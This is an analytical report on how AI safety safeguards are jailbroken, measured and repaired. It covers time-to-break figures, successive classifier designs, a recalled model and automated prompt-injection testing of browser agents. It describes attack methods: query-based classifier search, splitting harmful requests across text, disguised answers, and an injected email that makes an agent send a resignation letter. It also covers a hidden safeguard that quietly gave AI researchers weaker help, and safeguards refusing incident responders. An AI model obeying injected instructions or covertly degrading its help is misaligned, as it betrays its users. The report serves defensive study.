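The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compared two leading models released six months apart. On the first, an expert took 10 minutes to find and apply a public jailbreak for biological misuse. On the second, an expert took over seven hours and had to invent a new attack. With these jailbreaks, the first model complied with 98% of harmful requests and the second with 89%. By then, the institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested.

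The testers pose as attackers and record how long they take to find a jailbreak that reliably extracts forbidden information about as accurate as a similar model without safeguards would give. This time measures how hard the safeguard is to break, but not how much a novice could do with the answers.

Two models are weak evidence of a trend. If the chance of finding a jailbreak is the same in every hour of searching, a single search that took 7 hours is compatible, at the 95% level, with a true average anywhere from about 2 hours to more than 270. The 10-minute figure is not directly comparable, because the tester mostly had to look up something other people had found.

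The institute also doesn't say whether the same company made both models, and how long safeguards hold varies a great deal between companies. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at the institute, Davies says they held for about 30 minutes on one developer's recent model and about 5 hours on another's. The other gaps the institute measured are just as wide.

| Comparison | Easier to break | Harder to break |
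|---|---|---|
| Earlier and later model, biological misuse | 10 minutes | over 7 hours |
| Two developers' recent models, biological misuse | 30 minutes | about 5 hours |
| One model, other harmful requests and biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours |
| Open-weight model and well-defended hosted model | 20 minutes | 5 hours |

The third row shows why a company can report strong safeguards while users are posting embarrassing outputs from the same model. Some classifiers cover only one kind of request. Biological weapons are also easier to block than most subjects, because fewer harmless requests resemble the dangerous ones. Hacking is probably among the hardest, since defenders ask for much the same help as attackers do.

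More capable models don't automatically have better safeguards. In a public competition that the institute helped run, models' scores on a science test explained less than 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attacks. The institute concludes that robustness depends mostly on how much a company spends on building and testing its defences.

### What an expert hour measures

Expert hours are a rough measure of the effort needed to produce a new attack variant, because the time taken depends on what help the expert has. OpenAI let the institute's testers read its exact policy wording and the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, and see immediately how the classifiers had labelled each message. In earlier work on biological safeguards, OpenAI also switched off some protections so that testers could attack the others separately. A real attacker has none of these advantages,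 so the same jailbreak would normally take an outsider longer. The institute expects a novice to need far longer than its experts.

The hours overstate the strength of safeguards in two other ways. They exclude computing time, so a tester with better software can break an unchanged safeguard in fewer hours. They also count only the time taken to first find a jailbreak, and anyone who receives it can use it in minutes. Davies himself calls time-to-break a "pretty rough metric".

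Whether seven hours is a long time depends on how quickly the company responds. Suppose a company takes three days to notice and block each jailbreak, and attackers then work round the clock to find the next one. If they need 30 minutes, they have a working jailbreak 99% of the time. If they need 7 hours, the share is still 91%, and at 100 hours it is 42%. To get it below 10% against attackers who need 7 hours, the company would have to find and block each jailbreak within about 47 minutes. At these speeds, making the next jailbreak harder to find and blocking the last one sooner both help a lot, but neither is enough alone.

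Safeguards can also be measured by how much money it takes to break them. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, built a toolkit that automatically combines known jailbreak techniques, and estimated what an attacker would spend to find a combination that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one field. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts this cost at $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 across every field tested, and under $300 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The toolkit found no such combination for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimates that finding one would cost more than $14,000.

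GPT-5.6 Sol belongs to the family of models that the institute repeatedly broke within hours. FAR.AI's results are compatible with the institute's because FAR.AI's main figures assume a low-effort attacker, while the institute's experts had inside information and could invent new methods. A safeguard can therefore be strong against every attack already in circulation and still fail against a few specialists. Breaking some models also costs a hundred times as much as breaking others, which limits what any one company can achieve, since an attacker refused by one model can try a cheaper target.

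### Four versions of one defence

Anthropic's published test results for successive versions of its Constitutional Classifiers are the best available record of a defender learning from attacks. Anthropic trains the classifiers on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a set of written rules about which content to allow and which to block. The rules here mainly concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This approach differs from the rapid-response method described earlier, which starts from an observed jailbreak.

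To test a prototype, Anthropic gave 183 outside participants ten forbidden questions and counted a jailbreak as universal only if it got detailed answers to all ten. By the institute's count, human attackers then spent over 3,700 hours on the early system and fully succeeded once. But Anthropic found that the system raised computing costs by 23.7% and refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points.

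*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's next changes. The older design used separate classifiers for the prompt and the answer, and further testing showed that attackers could exploit this separation. Some scattered a harmful request through harmless-looking text. Others had the model disguise its answer so that it made sense only to someone who had read the prompt. These tricks often made the model's answers worse. One cut Claude Opus 4's score on a hard science test from 74% to 49%, and another cut it to 32%, but the difference between the two suggests that attackers could find less damaging versions.

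The first change was an "exchange classifier", which keeps checking the answer together with the prompt while the model writes. It was harder to fool but cost 50% more to run.

The second change reduced the computation needed. A small classifier screened every conversation and passed about 10% of them to a larger one. Many false alarms from the small classifier were acceptable because they led only to further screening. Microsoft's antivirus service layers its checks for the same reason.

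In the third change, a linear probe replaced the small classifier. While a model writes, it computes large sets of internal numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score for harmfulness:

score = w · a + b

Here a is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, and b is a constant. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation.

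A harmful conversation usually starts harmlessly, but the training label covers the whole conversation, so ordinary training would make the probe treat innocent openings as signs of harm. Cunningham and colleagues therefore focused the training on the passages that the probe scored as most harmful. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens (words or parts of words) so that one odd word wouldn't trigger an alarm.

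When the probe's score passes a threshold, a larger classifier reads the conversation, and the system combines the two:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The combination did better than either part alone, because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

### What the testers achieved against each version

Anthropic paid outside testers to try to make each version answer eight forbidden questions. In the table, a serious break is a jailbreak that got the model to answer at least six of them with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. A universal jailbreak did this for all eight.

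| Version | Attempts | Serious breaks | Breaks per million attempts | Universal jailbreaks | Real traffic refused | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

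The clearest result is that the newest version needs less than 4% as much computing as the version in the first row. It refuses slightly more real traffic than the two versions before it, but far less than the original 0.38%.

The gain in robustness is less certain, because serious breaks are rare. At the rate in the first row, testers would be expected to make about 3.7 serious breaks in 198,000 attempts, and they would make one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Across the three newer versions, testers made 8 breaks, compared with about 19 expected at that rate, and chance is a less likely explanation for this larger gap. But this calculation treats attempts as independent, and Anthropic also changed the questions, the rewards and the model being protected over the same period.

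Outside experts working separately from the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for the third version, though this took substantial effort and automated tools. The zero in that version's row therefore applies only to the paid programme's testers.

The time taken to break the safeguards shows a less consistent trend than the number of breaks per attempt. The four universal jailbreaks against the first version took an average of 27 hours each, and the one against the exchange classifier took 100 hours. Serious breaks of the third version took 33 hours on average, and the only serious break of the newest version took 30 hours.

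That last figure counts only the time of the tester who succeeded. All the testers together spent about 1,736 hours on the newest version, and an attacker who can't know in advance whether they will succeed early should plan on a figure closer to that total. No one found a universal jailbreak in that time. If every hour had the same chance of success, the 95% lower bound on the average time per universal jailbreak would be about 580 hours. These hours aren't comparable with the institute's seven hours, because the testers, their access and the standard for success all differed.

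### Watching accounts as well as messages

The AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported in February 2026 that automated search had defeated strong classifiers at Anthropic and OpenAI by observing only whether each message was blocked. A classifier that judges one message at a time has no good defence against this, because each decision gives the search a little information.

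But the search needed about 660,000 queries against Anthropic's system and 800,000 against OpenAI's, and it ran on accounts that the companies had exempted from bans. The institute notes that so many blocked messages would probably have got an ordinary account banned. It recommends that companies look for suspicious patterns across many conversations.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a classifier wrongly blocks 0.05% of harmless messages, and the company suspends any account with ten blocks in its last 1,000 messages. An ordinary user can expect one block in every 2,000 messages and will almost never reach ten by chance. An attacker who has half of all attempts blocked reaches ten after about 20 messages, so a search of 660,000 queries would use up about 33,000 accounts. The suspensions make a variant harder to find even though the classifier is no more accurate, and the company can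 also look for accounts being opened in bulk.

Some honest users are blocked more often than others. A virologist may trigger the classifier every working day, so automatic suspension would hit the people with the best reasons to ask. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a range of milder responses. OpenAI can watch an account more closely, make the model refuse more of that account's borderline requests, or ask the user to apply for a programme that gives vetted researchers wider access. It reserves bans for the more worrying cases. Attackers can still divide their work between accounts and products so that none looks suspicious on its own, a risk that OpenAI includes in its threat model.

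Monitoring accounts is a poor defence against someone who already has a working jailbreak, because that person triggers few blocks. It is most useful before an attacker's first success, because it makes a jailbreak harder to find.

### Faster patching or better design

Testers could need longer to break safeguards because companies fix known jailbreaks sooner, or because they design safeguards in which new ones are harder to find. The institute credits both, listing quick repair alongside safety training and real-time monitoring. Nobody seems to have separated the two effects by testing one design at several patching speeds, but the available evidence favours design as the main cause.

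Patching probably explains part of the increase from 10 minutes to seven hours. Testers broke the first model with a public jailbreak, and a company that promptly blocks public jailbreaks forces attackers to find their own. How long that takes depends on the rest of the safeguard. OpenAI patched GPT-5.6 after each round, and testers often broke the safeguards again within hours. Anthropic's improvement, by contrast, came with changes to the classifiers' input. Giving one classifier both sides of a conversation blocked a family of attacks, or at least made them much harder.

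Speed still mattered in a different way, because Anthropic learned from repeated testing which design to change. Each round was useful because it gave the company a better understanding of why the defence had failed. A company that only blocks the reported jailbreak finishes the round faster but learns less from it.

Results for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, also suggest that design matters. OpenAI trained the model itself against automated attackers, then tested it without its classifiers on a fixed set of jailbreaks, half of them written by an attacker not used in training. Astra resisted 97% of the jailbreaks seeking high-risk biological help and 92% of those seeking help with hacking, while GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 6% and 59%. The prompts were written to beat earlier models, which exaggerates the gap. But Astra also did better against separate attackers that adapted over several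 turns and had played no part in its training.

Four private testing firms found no jailbreak of Astra that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. That is encouraging, but the system card's account of the safeguards does not mention any attack by the institute. OpenAI had fixed everything private testers found in GPT-5.6 before launch, yet the institute still expected to find more.

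## The Claude Fable 5 jailbreak and its fix, June to July 2026

The AI Security Institute attacks many models in private, so developers can fix the flaws it finds before the public learns of them. In June 2026, however, the US government received a report of a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 just after Anthropic had released the model. Anthropic withdrew the model worldwide and brought it back in July with a new safety classifier, which blocked the reported attack but also blocked harmless requests more often.

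### From release to recall

Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model on 9 June. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for defensive security work. Claude Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards and went to the public. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had initially considered Mythos too dangerous to release.

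Europa Press' *Vulneran la seguridad de Claude Fable 5 en menos de 48 horas* (2026) reported that one researcher got past the filters within two days. The report that alarmed the government came from Amazon, whose researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards.

The timeline below draws on Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), and Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Times are US Eastern.

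| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both down, according to a source at the company |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives an export-control order |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access to Fable 5 |
| 26 June | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
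| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns |

The order barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including US residents and Anthropic employees. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, this was the first time the government had used such powers to restrict an AI model.

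### Why 18 days is not the repair time

The controls lasted 18 days, but repairing the classifier may have taken much less time. Anthropic spent about two weeks reviewing the evidence with the government, Amazon and others. Government researchers also tested the new safeguards. Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic for weeks to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

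The return of Mythos 5 also suggests that the timetable depended more on approval than on engineering. Some organisations got it back four days before the government cleared Fable 5, even though Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards.

If Anthropic started work on the classifier after the order, it needed at most 18 days to finish. That fits the company's 2025 aim of strengthening classifiers within days to weeks, but it doesn't show how fast Anthropic could have acted with the model still online. Once the model was offline, nobody could use the jailbreak, so a slower fix gave attackers no extra time to exploit it.

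The quick response was the withdrawal, which ended the attack about nine hours after the government's call. The technique had worked on the public model for less than three and a half days. Like the website owners who went offline during PHP2Shell, Anthropic stopped the attack by cutting off all of the model's users, including the legitimate ones.

### What Amazon's researchers did

Anthropic shared the report with Katie Moussouris, who founded the security company Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. She describes it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to fix it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested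 the repairs.

Anthropic adds that in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. The company found that several less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Every other model it tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique gave access to routine defensive work but to none of the abilities that set Mythos apart.

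Officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous hacking capabilities (Fortune, 2026). White House adviser David Sacks said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and reluctantly imposed the export controls after he refused (Fortune, 2026). A senior official told Fox Business that the company hadn't taken the request seriously enough (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic said the order gave no details of the security concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence.

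The government had some reason to worry. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, so only the safeguards kept the public from using abilities that Anthropic itself had restricted. On 12 June, officials couldn't be sure how far the technique would reach. The exploit demonstration also arguably falls in a category that the classifiers are supposed to block under Anthropic's rules.

Anthropic's comparison answers part of this concern by showing that the outputs in the report gave an attacker little or nothing new. It is weaker evidence about what else the technique could do, because known and planted flaws make an easy test. If every model passes, the test can't show whether Fable 5 would have gone further than the others on harder code. Testing the technique on obscure flaws that only Mythos could find would have been more informative.

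On the evidence published so far, withdrawing the model for everyone looks disproportionate. CyberScoop reports that dozens of security experts signed an open letter against the controls, and that Senator Mark Warner questioned whether national security was the real motive. But the government had no agreed way to judge the report's severity, and CNAS thinks this was a large part of why the jailbreak became a crisis.

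### A fix for one technique

Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the output may be too vague to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user sees a notice. According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extremely strong.

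Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* describes the fix as a single filter tuned to one technique. Anthropic's 99% figure covers only that technique, so it is a poor guide to how well the filter will stop the next one. The company has published no equivalent figure for variants, and Peng and colleagues' retrained classifier let through far more variants than attacks of the types it was trained on.

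Variants of this jailbreak should be especially hard to block because Amazon's researchers used a request that programmers routinely make. Many other jailbreaks wrap a forbidden request in strange text or an invented story, which a classifier can learn to recognise. A model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, and many other programming tasks also involve noticing flaws. Moussouris argued before the fix that Anthropic couldn't remove the model's ability to find flaws without making it worse at defence.

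The side effects partly support her view. Anthropic says the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. But those false positives also suggest that the classifier responds to more than Amazon's exact prompts, since one limited to those prompts would not flag ordinary debugging. It probably stops some close variants too.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, goes further in *The Once And Future Fable #3*. He argues that nobody can make a model impossible to jailbreak, and that in this case the system was working as intended. CNAS agrees that no classifier perfectly separates harmful requests from harmless ones, but holds that good defences can still make the remaining gaps hard to find. Anthropic said at launch that it expected people to find jailbreaks. It therefore makes sense to judge a fix by how much harder it makes the next attack, which the company's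 figure doesn't measure.

### The safety margin

Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls these requests the "safety margin", and made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In a post after the relaunch, Anthropic explained how its cybersecurity classifiers should treat four kinds of request.

| Kind of request | Examples | Intended treatment |
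|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware, sabotaging power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't | Block until Anthropic can better verify who is asking |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign | Debugging, repairing known flaws, analysing logs | Allow, though the margin will catch some by mistake |

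A simple calculation shows why blocking harmless requests can be reasonable. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, H the extra harm if Fable 5 answers it instead of the weaker model, and f the cost to an honest user of getting the weaker model's answer. Blocking is worthwhile if:

p × H > (1 − p) × f

If allowing a harmful request does 999 times as much harm (H) as blocking a harmless one (f), the classifier should block any request with more than a 0.1% chance of being harmful. Near that threshold, about 999 of every 1,000 blocked requests are harmless. Sending blocked requests to a weaker model instead of refusing them lowers f, which justifies blocking requests that are even less likely to be harmful.

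In the formula, the disagreement over Amazon's report is about the size of H. If weaker models can do the same task, H is close to zero and blocking it achieves almost nothing. If the technique might reach abilities that only Mythos has, H could be very large, and even a small chance of misuse would justify a block.

The margin makes jailbreaks less dangerous, because an attacker who gets slightly past the classifier reaches only low-risk material. But it also means the classifier blocks many requests only as a precaution, and when one of these is answered, an outsider sees what looks like a successful jailbreak. A wider margin can therefore lead to more reports of jailbreaks that do little harm. Anthropic puts every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by the end of June in this category.

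Even when blocks are fairly infrequent, almost all of them can fall on honest users. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reports that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. If they triggered in exactly 5% and one session in 10,000 was malicious (an invented figure), at least 499 of every 500 affected sessions would belong to honest users.

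### Loosening the biology classifier

The margin was widest in biology, where Anthropic blocked almost all requests to Fable 5 at launch. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the model could outperform experts on some complex tasks and might give real help to someone making a biological weapon. The company didn't want to delay the whole model for the extra weeks or months it would have taken to develop a narrower classifier.

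On 7 August, about two months after launch, Anthropic replaced the classifier. It had revised the written rules behind the training data to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In its tests, about 85% fewer biology requests went to a weaker model. Users should now get answers from Fable 5 to ordinary questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, so professional biologists gained much less.

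A company can reduce false positives by blocking less, but that also lets more harmful requests through. Anthropic says it instead trained the classifier to better distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, and that it checked that the new version still generally blocks harmful and dual-use research requests. The 85% figure measures only the benefit to users. To judge the effect on safety, outsiders would also need to know the share of harmful requests that each version misses.

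Starting strict and loosening later is still a good use of fast iteration. While the classifier is crude, its mistakes mostly inconvenience honest users, whose complaints help the company find them. A company that starts loose and tightens later learns from successful attacks, which in biology could be catastrophic. The June fix instead made the safeguards stricter, adding false positives to block one technique sooner, much as Stein and colleagues preferred a rough filter now to a better one later. The August update didn't cover those coding requests.

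### Showing users the block

Users could see Fable 5's cybersecurity and biology blocks from the start. But when another safeguard detected a request about developing frontier language models, Fable 5 gave less effective help without telling the user. After an outcry, Anthropic announced within two days of the launch that it would make this safeguard visible too.

Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduces Anthropic's explanation for hiding the safeguard. "Visible safeguards can be probed", the company said, so they have to be robust, which takes time. It said it could target a hidden safeguard more narrowly and so release the model quickly with very few false positives. Anthropic apologised and said it had made the wrong trade-off.

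Hiding a block does the most harm to people who trust the answer. A researcher might mistake Fable 5's deliberately weakened help for its best effort and abandon a good idea. If the block is visible, the researcher can rephrase the request, use another model or report the block as a mistake. Those reports also help Anthropic, which can't easily learn about false positives that nobody notices.

Attackers get feedback too. The only feedback the institute's automated search needed was whether a classifier had blocked each message. Developers who use Fable 5 through its API also get a reason for each refusal, so an attacker can learn which filter to work on. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris writes that a denial, or the absence of one, probably leaks information.

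How much a hidden block would conceal from an attacker depends on how easily the attacker can check the answer. An attacker who asks for an exploit can run it and see whether it works, so quietly giving a worse answer gains the defender little time. Advice on AI research is harder to check, so a hidden block could mislead an attacker for longer, but it also misleads honest researchers most in this area.

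Anthropic was therefore probably right to make the blocks visible. It has other ways to limit what attackers learn, such as watching for accounts that trigger many blocks. It also keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks afterwards, a policy it says has real drawbacks with customers. But visible blocks have a drawback for honest users, because a classifier that has to withstand probing needs a wider margin and so blocks more harmless requests. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while it refined these classifiers.

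### Which jailbreaks need a fast fix

If every fix adds false positives, a company shouldn't rush out a fix for every jailbreak. Anthropic has proposed a severity scale, drafted with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, to decide which ones matter most. It scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available.
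- Breadth is the number of different targets or tasks it works on.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can learn the technique.

The scores add up to a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers can raise the level, for example if the company has no quick way to block the jailbreak, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets level 0.

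According to Anthropic, Amazon's technique gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from other models. If so, it would rate level 0 on the scale, however easy it was to use. That rating would have given Anthropic no reason to hurry, and the company could have spent longer on a classifier that interfered less with debugging.

Capability gain also changes over time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw before then would have been serious, but one that does so today scores zero because every scanner detects it. Speed therefore matters most soon after a model pulls ahead of its rivals. An old, harmless bypass may also become dangerous if it still works on a more capable successor, so developers should score it again with each release.

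Adding the scores together hides a difference that affects how quickly the company needs to respond. Suppose each criterion runs from 0 to 4. A secret, difficult jailbreak that gives experts broad new abilities could score 4, 4, 0 and 0, and a public trick that helps slightly with a few tasks could score 1, 1, 3 and 3, so both would total 8. The company might have time to fix the secret one carefully, but would need an emergency plan in case it leaked. The public one is already in use, but a slow fix would do little harm. A response rule should therefore use the separate scores as well as the total.

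Anthropic says it will start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms that a jailbreak is among the most severe, such as one that attackers are using to cripple power grids or banks. Slow confirmation would still leave users exposed. To speed this up, Anthropic is setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock and has invited researchers to submit jailbreaks through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws.

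CNAS proposed its own criteria a few days before Anthropic outlined the scale. The two overlap heavily, but CNAS also considers whether a jailbreak works only for a single answer or throughout a long task by an AI agent. It wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to reproduce each jailbreak, try it on other companies' models and assess its severity. Such an assessment would have been useful in June, when Anthropic had a commercial interest in a low rating and its critics in government had already taken a public position.

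### Old jailbreaks that still work

A fix also has to last. In December 2026, iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) reported a complaint from a researcher who, with colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's computer security team, had described seven ways to jailbreak language models. Two worked on Claude, and Anthropic marked them "resolved" after he reported them. When he later retried one, which he calls Inception, exactly the same prompts worked. He says that even a basic blocklist would have caught them and that the company didn't answer his messages.

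The technique may be much older than his July report. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) described a jailbreak with the same name in April 2025, and CERT/CC listed Claude among the affected services. If the two jailbreaks are the same, the technique has been public for more than 19 months.

This is one person's account, and he doesn't name the version of Claude. Inception is a different technique from the one the June fix addressed, so his account is not evidence that the fix failed. Some of the answers he obtained, such as instructions for making petrol bombs, may fall outside the fields that Fable 5's classifiers cover. A company could reasonably put less effort into blocking information that is easy to find elsewhere.

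Marking such a jailbreak as resolved is harder to justify if the original prompts still work. Majumdar and Chavan's result that a defender can eventually block every attack assumes that later updates don't undo repairs, but a developer replaces its models every few months, and each replacement might undo some. Anthropic has already released Fable 5.1 and 5.2 since Fable 5, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2*. Rerunning every reported jailbreak on each new model would take very little work and would catch the failure the researcher describes.

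### When safeguards refuse the defenders

False positives can also slow down defence in other organisations. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company's security team first tried to analyse the attack with a leading US model, but the model's safeguards blocked the work. Hugging Face said such models "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). The team switched to GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. *AI defenders are fighting under rules their attackers don’t have*, by Milner and Weinberger, reports that the team ran it on Hugging Face's own systems, which also kept stolen passwords and other evidence inside the company.

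The complaint is credible, because investigators have to show a model the same commands and malware that an attacker would use. Anthropic lists log analysis, incident response and malware analysis among the benign uses its classifiers should allow. But Hugging Face didn't name the model that refused, so the refusal can't be attributed to Fable 5 or its June fix. The delay seems to have been short, since the team reconstructed the attack within hours. A company without the skill to set up its own model during an attack would have lost more time.

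Some critics take the incident as proof that safeguards restrict defenders but not attackers. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* quotes one security chief who stresses that the attacking agent faced no restrictions. But SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* explains that OpenAI had deliberately reduced its models' refusals for a test. Criminals don't get that version of a hosted model, although they can use open-weight models, as Hugging Face did.

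In the four-phase cycle, a refusal like this lengthens the Detect phase of the separate attack that the user is investigating. The term f in the earlier formula should then include the harm an intruder does while investigators look for another tool, which could be far greater than the annoyance of a worse answer. This is a strong argument for narrowing the margin around defensive work or exempting some users from it.

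Diana Kelley, security chief at Noma Security, told SecureWorld that no leading provider offered verified incident responders a way around its safeguards. Verification would have to happen before an attack, because nobody can check credentials carefully during one, and attackers would try to steal approved accounts. Moussouris doubts that most organisations will ever qualify for Mythos. Until more do, a hosted model's safeguards can leave defenders and attackers using the same open-weight models. Verified access would let defenders use the stronger hosted model, while attackers would still have to get past its safeguards.

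## Browser agents trained against an automated attacker

Anthropic repaired Fable 5 after outsiders found a way past its safeguards. A developer can also attack its own product and try to fix each weakness before an outsider finds it. OpenAI does this with its web-browsing AI agents, for which the main threat is prompt injection.

### A resignation letter in place of an out-of-office reply

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) gives an example from the company's tests. An attacker sends the user an email containing instructions meant for the agent. When the user later asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent comes across the email, treats the instructions as genuine, and sends the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead of writing the reply.

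The attack works because the model receives the user's request and the contents of the inbox together, as text. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* that current models don't perfectly separate instructions they should follow from data they should only read. More capable models don't necessarily do this better, and some that were better at following instructions were also easier to attack.

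Browser agents are especially exposed because any web page, advertisement, shared document or calendar invitation can carry an attack, and the agent may be able to send email, move money or delete files. The harmful request can also look ordinary. People sometimes ask for help with a resignation letter, and this one was harmful only because the request did not come from the user.

### OpenAI's loop

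OpenAI launched Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent, in October 2025. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, called prompt injection a "frontier, unsolved security problem" at the time (Fortune, 2025). Two months later, the company described how it was trying to stay ahead of attackers.

The attacker is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to find prompt injections that work on the agent. It proposes an injection and sends it to a simulator, which predicts how the agent would respond and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker revises the injection and tests it again several times before producing a final version.

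This record is much more useful than a success or failure result alone. Some of the attacks steer the agent through tens or even hundreds of steps, so a failure result at the end would reveal little about what went wrong.

OpenAI then trains the agent on the attacks that succeed, so that it learns to ignore the planted instructions and continue with the user's task. OpenAI can also use the records of these attacks to find weaknesses in the monitoring, the agent's safety instructions, or other safeguards, and it can add methods it sees real attackers using to the loop. By December, OpenAI had found a new class of attack this way and had given every Atlas user a retrained agent and stronger surrounding safeguards.

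### What the head start is worth

OpenAI expects to find weaknesses before outside attackers do because it can see the agent's hidden reasoning, knows its own defences and has a lot of computing power. If it finds and repairs a weakness first, the exposure share for that attack is zero. By contrast, a defender who blocks jailbreaks after observing them can act only once at least one has succeeded. Outside attackers also can't learn from the rounds of attack and repair that OpenAI runs internally, because they don't see them.

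But Atlas was already publicly available during these rounds, so attackers could test injections on their own accounts, much as malware authors test files in private. A company that hosts the model does have some chance of noticing these tests.

OpenAI published no attack success rates from before and after the update, so its description could fit a fall from 40% to 20% or from 2% to 0.1%. OpenAI also didn't report how long a round takes, how the retrained agent does against attackers it wasn't trained against, or whether the agent now ignores instructions it should follow, such as when a user asks it to carry out the steps in a colleague's email.

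OpenAI says that its attacking model found strategies that had not appeared in its human testing or in outside reports. This result is a good reason to use an automated attacker, but it also suggests that different attackers find different weaknesses, so people may still find some that the model misses.

### Google's retrained Gemini

Google had published the kind of figures that OpenAI left out. Shi and colleagues built several automated attackers, trained Gemini 2.5 on successful attacks, and compared it with Gemini 2.0. Both models are now old, but the test shows how much the choice of attacker matters.

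The researchers first reused attacks developed against Gemini 2.0. These had worked 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 but worked only 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. They then let the attackers develop new attacks against Gemini 2.5. In the tests below, the attacker tries to make the agent leak a passport number through an email or a calendar entry.

| How the attacker searches | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
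|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branching search through rewordings | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| One model proposes, another criticises | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Adding random text | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The average of the six rates fell from 89% to 42%, a real improvement but much smaller than the first test suggested. Google's training examples had included the email tool but not the calendar tool. After training, random-text attacks almost always failed on both tools, but the best attack in ordinary language still worked almost every time on the calendar tool. Finding that attack took 2,160 queries, half as many as against the old model.

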